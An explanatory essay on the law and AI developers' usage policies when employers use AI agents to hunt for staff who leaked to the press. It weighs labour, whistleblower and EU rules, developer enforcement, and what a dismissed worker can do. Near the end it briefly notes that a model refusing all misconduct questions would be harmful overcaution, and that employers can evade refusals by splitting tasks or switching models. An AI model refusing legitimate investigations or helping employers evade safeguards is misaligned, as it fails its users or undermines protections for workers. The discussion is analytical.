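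American labour law protects some leaks to the press. The National Labor Relations Act allows most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to reporters. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, and it generally doesn't protect someone pursuing a purely personal complaint. California also forbids employers from disciplining employees for disclosing information about working conditions, but its law doesn't permit employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. A plan to close three offices is partly about working conditions and partly a business secret, so a court could find it hard to decide whether the law protects an employee who leaks it.

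The search can be unlawful too. Employers generally may not spy on union activity, so an AI agent that looks for staff who are organizing could break the law before the employer disciplines anyone. SB 947 also bars California employers from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his response to an anonymous letter, which included trying to identify its author.

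### Employees of AI companies

Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, reported that California's SB 53 requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower provisions have applied since 1 January 2026 and cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of a company's engineers and office staff therefore have to rely on the general laws.

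SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists, so an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general has much clearer protection than one who sends the same document to a newspaper. The list also doesn't obviously include a private evaluator such as METR, which could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak.

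In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects workers at any company that comes under the Act, including an employer that uses AI but doesn't develop it.

### The invented firm in the EU

Suppose the worker at the hypothetical firm is in Germany, and an agent ranks her first among the 40 readers in March 2027. A manager reads the messages, hears her explanation and dismisses her. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't either, because a person made the decision, but the firm still needed a lawful basis for reading her messages and must answer her request for her data. If the employees have elected a works council, the firm must consult it before dismissing her, or the dismissal is void. German courts also require an employer to hear a worker's side before dismissing her on suspicion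 alone, which neither developer requires.

If the firm does the same in March 2028, its agent is probably high-risk because it profiles staff. In that case, the firm should have told the works council and the workers about the agent before using it, and the dismissed worker can ask what part the agent played in the decision. If the firm built the agent itself from a general model, it may also have a provider's duties, which it could not complete in the week after a leak.

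Now suppose the memo showed that the firm was illegally dumping chemicals. The worker reported this to the environmental regulator, received no answer within the legal deadline and then gave the memo to the journalist. The directive probably protects her, and a better review wouldn't make the dismissal lawful.

### The invented firm in California

California's SB 947 would not yet apply to a dismissal in March 2027. Most employment in the state is "at will", so the firm can normally dismiss someone for any lawful reason or none. The state's privacy rules apply only if no person was properly involved in the decision. If the firm used Claude, Anthropic's policy is therefore likely to require more of it than state law does.

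From July 2027, the firm has to corroborate the ranking if it relies primarily on it. If the reviewer confirms that the worker's email to the journalist was about an unrelated event, the ranking is misleading and the firm may not use it against her. If the reviewer instead finds an email with the memo attached, the firm can proceed, but it has to send the separate notice as well as the dismissal letter.

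However, the memo was about office closures. If the worker shared it on behalf of colleagues who were organizing against the closures, federal labour law may protect her, and the email would only show that she exercised a legal right. The firm should ask a lawyer whether the disclosure might be protected before it asks an agent to identify the source. The published article and the memo are usually enough to start answering that question, and the firm will find it easier to answer honestly before it knows who the source is.

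## Enforcement and what a worker can do about a breach

A developer can warn an employer that breaks its usage policy or cut off the employer's access, but it will rarely know that a leak investigation broke the employment rule. A dismissed worker is more likely to suspect a breach, but she has no clear right to enforce the policy. A breach may still help her, mainly as evidence in an employment law claim.

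### How a developer could find out

AI developers look for breaches mostly with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that detect particular kinds of violation during a conversation. OpenAI has monitored use with both automated and manual methods since November 2022. Before that, it required developers to register their applications, so it could have learned about a leak-finding tool before anyone used it.

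Classifiers work best when the whole breach is in the conversation, as when an employer asks for a disloyalty score for each of its 3,000 staff. In a leak investigation, a request to find the internal file that matches a news article looks harmless, because it could equally come from a press officer checking a quotation. Anthropic's policy allows even a recommendation to dismiss someone, provided that a person reviews it and the required notice is given. Both steps happen outside the conversation, so Anthropic could seldom tell from the conversation alone whether either was missed.

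Agents leave more traces, including the timing of their actions. If an agent locks a worker's account two seconds after identifying her as the leaker, nobody has had time to consider the evidence. A two-hour gap proves much less, because a manager may or may not have read the file in that time.

The developer may also have little to inspect by the time someone complains. Both companies offer to keep few or none of some business customers' prompts and outputs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can also ask Anthropic to destroy the customer's confidential information, including prompts and outputs, though Anthropic may keep what the law requires and copies in automated backups.

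The same terms require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Anthropic could therefore ask an employer for details outside the conversation, such as who reviewed a recommendation and when the employer told the worker. But Anthropic needs a reason to ask, and a person will usually have to provide one.

That person could be the worker, a colleague in human resources or a reviewer the firm overruled. Anthropic accepts reports by email about outputs that may be "inaccurate, biased, or harmful", which would include a false accusation of leaking. OpenAI provides a way to report misuse. But the worker may not know which company to write to, because neither policy requires her employer to name the model.

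Journalists and campaigners can also publicize a practice. OpenAI's reported leak-finding tool became public because someone spoke to a reporter. In June, OpenAI (2026) replied to Amnesty International by describing its restrictions on commercial users and the separate safeguards in its models. A general statement like this is much easier to obtain than an inquiry into one dismissal.

### What the developer can do to the employer

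The table combines Anthropic's usage policy and commercial terms, and uses a May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Milder measures | Warning, or slower or limited access | Limited access, or suspension of one user's account |
| Suspending the customer | If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or a user is breaking the policy | If the customer violates the agreement or policies |
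| Ending the contract for a breach | After 30 days' notice, if the breach is material and the customer has not fixed it | If the breach is material and the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of written notice |

The current version of OpenAI's agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The site's machine-written summary still lists policy violations among the grounds for suspension.

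Neither company has to prove a breach in court before suspending a customer. Anthropic can also end an employer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it could do so without deciding what "meaningfully review" means. But the terms don't cover how an employer can fix a dismissal that nobody reviewed. The employer might satisfy Anthropic by promising to review the next case, which wouldn't help the worker it has already dismissed.

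OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate. The customer is also responsible for everything its staff do under its account. An employer therefore can't excuse itself to OpenAI by blaming ChatGPT for naming the wrong person or an investigator for acting alone. Anthropic's commercial terms likewise leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate, but its usage policy requires that review for a High-risk AI Recommendation.

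An outsider can find it hard to tell which rules the employer promised OpenAI it would follow. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer follows the policies that were in force when it last signed, ordered or renewed. A firm that renewed in September 2026 might remain under the October 2025 wording for months after 20 November. The order form, which the worker will seldom have seen, also overrides the usage policies where the two conflict.

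### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The figures for the two previous half-years are in the August and February editions of the same page (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
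| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

None of these figures counts employment misuse separately. They also don't separate businesses from individuals, so a ban on an investigator's personal account would count the same as a ban on a company. In the latest edition, the grounds for a ban also include breaches of Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions. The page gives a separate figure for child safety, 5,005 pieces of content that Anthropic reported to the American clearinghouse for such material, but no equivalent for workers.

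The number of bans doubled during 2025, but the increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or wider grounds for a ban. The totals also leave out warnings and temporary restrictions, which seem more likely penalties for an otherwise reputable employer. Anthropic's European report doesn't supply the missing information, because it covers only some features of the Claude.ai service and not agents that employers build themselves.

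It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI has ever penalized an employer under an employment rule. The lack of public information doesn't mean much, because the current rules are new, although Anthropic has had some version since 2023, and a private warning might never become public.

### Whether the worker can sue under the policy

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly rules out a claim by the worker under the contract, stating that the parties intend nothing in it to give a third party "any right or cause of action". Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such express clause, so a worker could argue that they have a right to enforce them, but that argument is untested.

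California law governs those terms for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It sometimes lets a third party enforce a contract if the parties had a motivating purpose to benefit that person and allowing them to sue would fit the contract's aims. The worker could point out that Anthropic says its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals". Her employer would reply that it accepted the terms to get access to Claude, not to give its staff new rights.

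The employer would probably win this argument. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue her employer's payroll company under the contract between the two companies, because the purpose of the contract was to help the employer. The case differs in that a dismissed worker would be suing her employer rather than its supplier, but it shows how hard the test is to meet. For customers in Europe, Anthropic's terms follow Irish law, which generally doesn't let outsiders enforce a contract.

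Suing the developer for failing to stop the employer is also untested and looks harder still. Anthropic says only that it "may" act on a suspected violation. Both companies also require the customer to defend them against third-party claims over a use that broke their policies, and to pay any damages a court awards, so the worker's former employer could end up running the developer's defence.

### Using a breach in other ways

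Reporting a breach to the developer takes the worker little effort and might protect her colleagues. But she may never learn the result, because Anthropic owes the employer a duty of confidentiality that limits what it can tell her. A report also doesn't extend any legal deadline. In Germany, for example, she normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court.

The breach could be more useful as evidence in a dismissal claim. Where the claim depends partly on whether the employer investigated reasonably, as in Britain, the worker could argue that the employer had agreed to have a qualified person review the recommendation and didn't. A missing review is better evidence than a missing notice because it bears on whether the employer correctly identified the leaker. The employer could answer that employment law, not a software contract, sets the standard, and that its investigation was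 sound anyway. How much weight a tribunal would give the policy is untested.

In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone without a reasonable investigation. There, the breach might help a worker who claims that the leak was a pretext for something illegal, such as discrimination, though this argument is also untested. Skipping a promised safeguard could suggest that the firm had already chosen its culprit, but it could also be carelessness.

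To use a breach at all, she has to find out about it. She should ask the employer in writing:

- whether AI recommended anything about her, and which developer's model produced it
- who reviewed the recommendation, what records they read and whether they could change the result
- which version of the usage policy applied
- whether the firm has preserved the prompts, the outputs and the reviewer's notes.

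The last question is urgent because OpenAI's agreement normally requires it to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending. But OpenAI may keep content that broke its rules, and if it has suspended or terminated the customer, it may share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. A dismissed worker could claim to be such a third party, though this argument is also untested. A court order is more dependable. Anthropic may disclose a customer's confidential information when a court requires it, after notifying the customer where it can.

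Suppose the firm dismisses the worker without mentioning AI, and a colleague tells her that security used Claude. She reports this to Anthropic, which asks the firm what happened. The firm admits that the manager relied on Claude's ranking, sends her a late notice that it used AI, and promises to do better. Anthropic may accept that and close the matter. She still has no job, but if her lawyer can obtain the firm's answer to Anthropic, it could be the best document in her case.

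### Developers that investigate their own staff

Enforcement is weakest when the employer is also the developer, because the company would have to decide whether to penalize itself. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, which, read literally, includes its own security team. An internal model that isn't a product might fall outside those words, and the same question arises over the "special version" of ChatGPT that The Decoder described.

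A developer can see far more of an investigation into its own staff than of one run by a customer, because it holds both the model's logs and the personnel file. But the people who enforce the policy work for the same executives as the people running the investigation. An outside reviewer with access to both sets of records would make a finding of compliance more believable. Without one, an employee has to rely on the law and on the company's embarrassment at ignoring rules it sets for everyone else.

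A developer that uses a competitor's model to look for a leaker is an ordinary customer, so the competitor's policy applies. The developer might not want to show a competitor its internal messages, though.

### Government employers

A government agency may have different rules from a private firm using the same model. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. A defence ministry could plausibly argue that finding whoever leaked classified plans is part of its mission. A town council would find that argument harder to make if it wanted to know who told the local paper about parking charges, and the standard terms probably apply to it anyway.

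OpenAI approves specific uses, so an agency's permission to analyse foreign intelligence wouldn't cover investigations of its own staff. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships also commit it to preserving "appropriate human judgment and accountability" in national security and law enforcement, but not in staff discipline generally.

The version of the policy that applies can also differ. Under a December 2024 copy of OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers, later material policy changes don't apply to a customer unless it agrees to them or the law requires them. A federal agency could therefore still be bound by older wording that no longer applies to private customers. A public employee may be able to request the contract under a freedom of information law, though the agency may black out the relevant clause.

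Public employees sometimes need the policy less. In the United States, those who can be fired only for cause have a constitutional right to hear the evidence and respond before they lose their jobs, which is more than either developer requires.

### Whether the model's refusal is enough

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic says this gives Claude ethical principles to reason from, rather than a list of banned topics. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh the value of helping against other considerations, including privacy and freedom from undue surveillance. Claude should also give a business the benefit of the doubt when an instruction plausibly has a legitimate purpose, as finding a leak often does.

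OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the business using the model, and those above an individual user's. Under the Model Spec, the model should also protect people's privacy. Under either document, a model would probably help match an article to a file and might well refuse to rank staff by disloyalty. It is harder to predict whether a model would produce a ranking based on access logs and messages, and the answer could depend on how the investigator words the request.

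A model's refusals can't replace enforcement of the employment rule, because the model can ask whether a qualified person will review its recommendation but can't check the investigator's answer. The worker also shouldn't expect Claude to warn her, because in the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic told Claude to rule out unauthorized reporting of misconduct to outsiders for the time being.

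Marks & Clerk notes that Claude can already enforce much of Anthropic's new ban on sustained cruelty towards its models by ending abusive conversations. This works because the cruelty takes place in the conversation. But an employer refused help with a leak investigation can split the task into parts that look innocent or switch to another model. Deliberately evading a safeguard breaks both companies' policies, but the developer has to detect the evasion before it can act.

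A model that refused every question about staff misconduct would also do harm, because it couldn't help someone investigating harassment. A more helpful model would name the records behind its conclusion, suggest innocent explanations and remind the investigator about review and disclosure. A careless employer might act on that reminder, but a dishonest one would ignore it.

### Are voluntary terms too weak?

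Workers have strong reasons not to rely on these terms. The developer earns its money from the employer, not the worker, and sees little of what the employer does. Cutting off a company of 3,000 people over one unreviewed dismissal would disrupt thousands of staff who had no part in it, so the most serious penalty is often too severe to use. The developer can also weaken the rule at any time, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs. An employer can avoid the rule altogether by using an open-weight model that has no such restriction.

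The case for the terms is that they take effect sooner and cover more employers than many statutes. California's law on AI and dismissal will take effect more than seven months after Anthropic's rule did, and the EU's high-risk duties for employment systems more than a year after. Anthropic's rule covers a small firm in a state with no AI employment law, and probably that firm's contractors too. Many companies will also comply without any threat, because their lawyers read supplier contracts and adding a sentence to a dismissal letter is easy. The comparison doesn't always favour the terms, since European data protection law is older than any of them and Illinois has required notice since January 2026.

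Marks & Clerk asks whether contractual terms are an adequate remedy or whether governments need to regulate and enforce. The terms clearly aren't enough for a worker who has already lost her job, since the developer can't order her employer to pay her anything. They may help more before the employer decides, when someone in human resources can still ask who has reviewed the recommendation.
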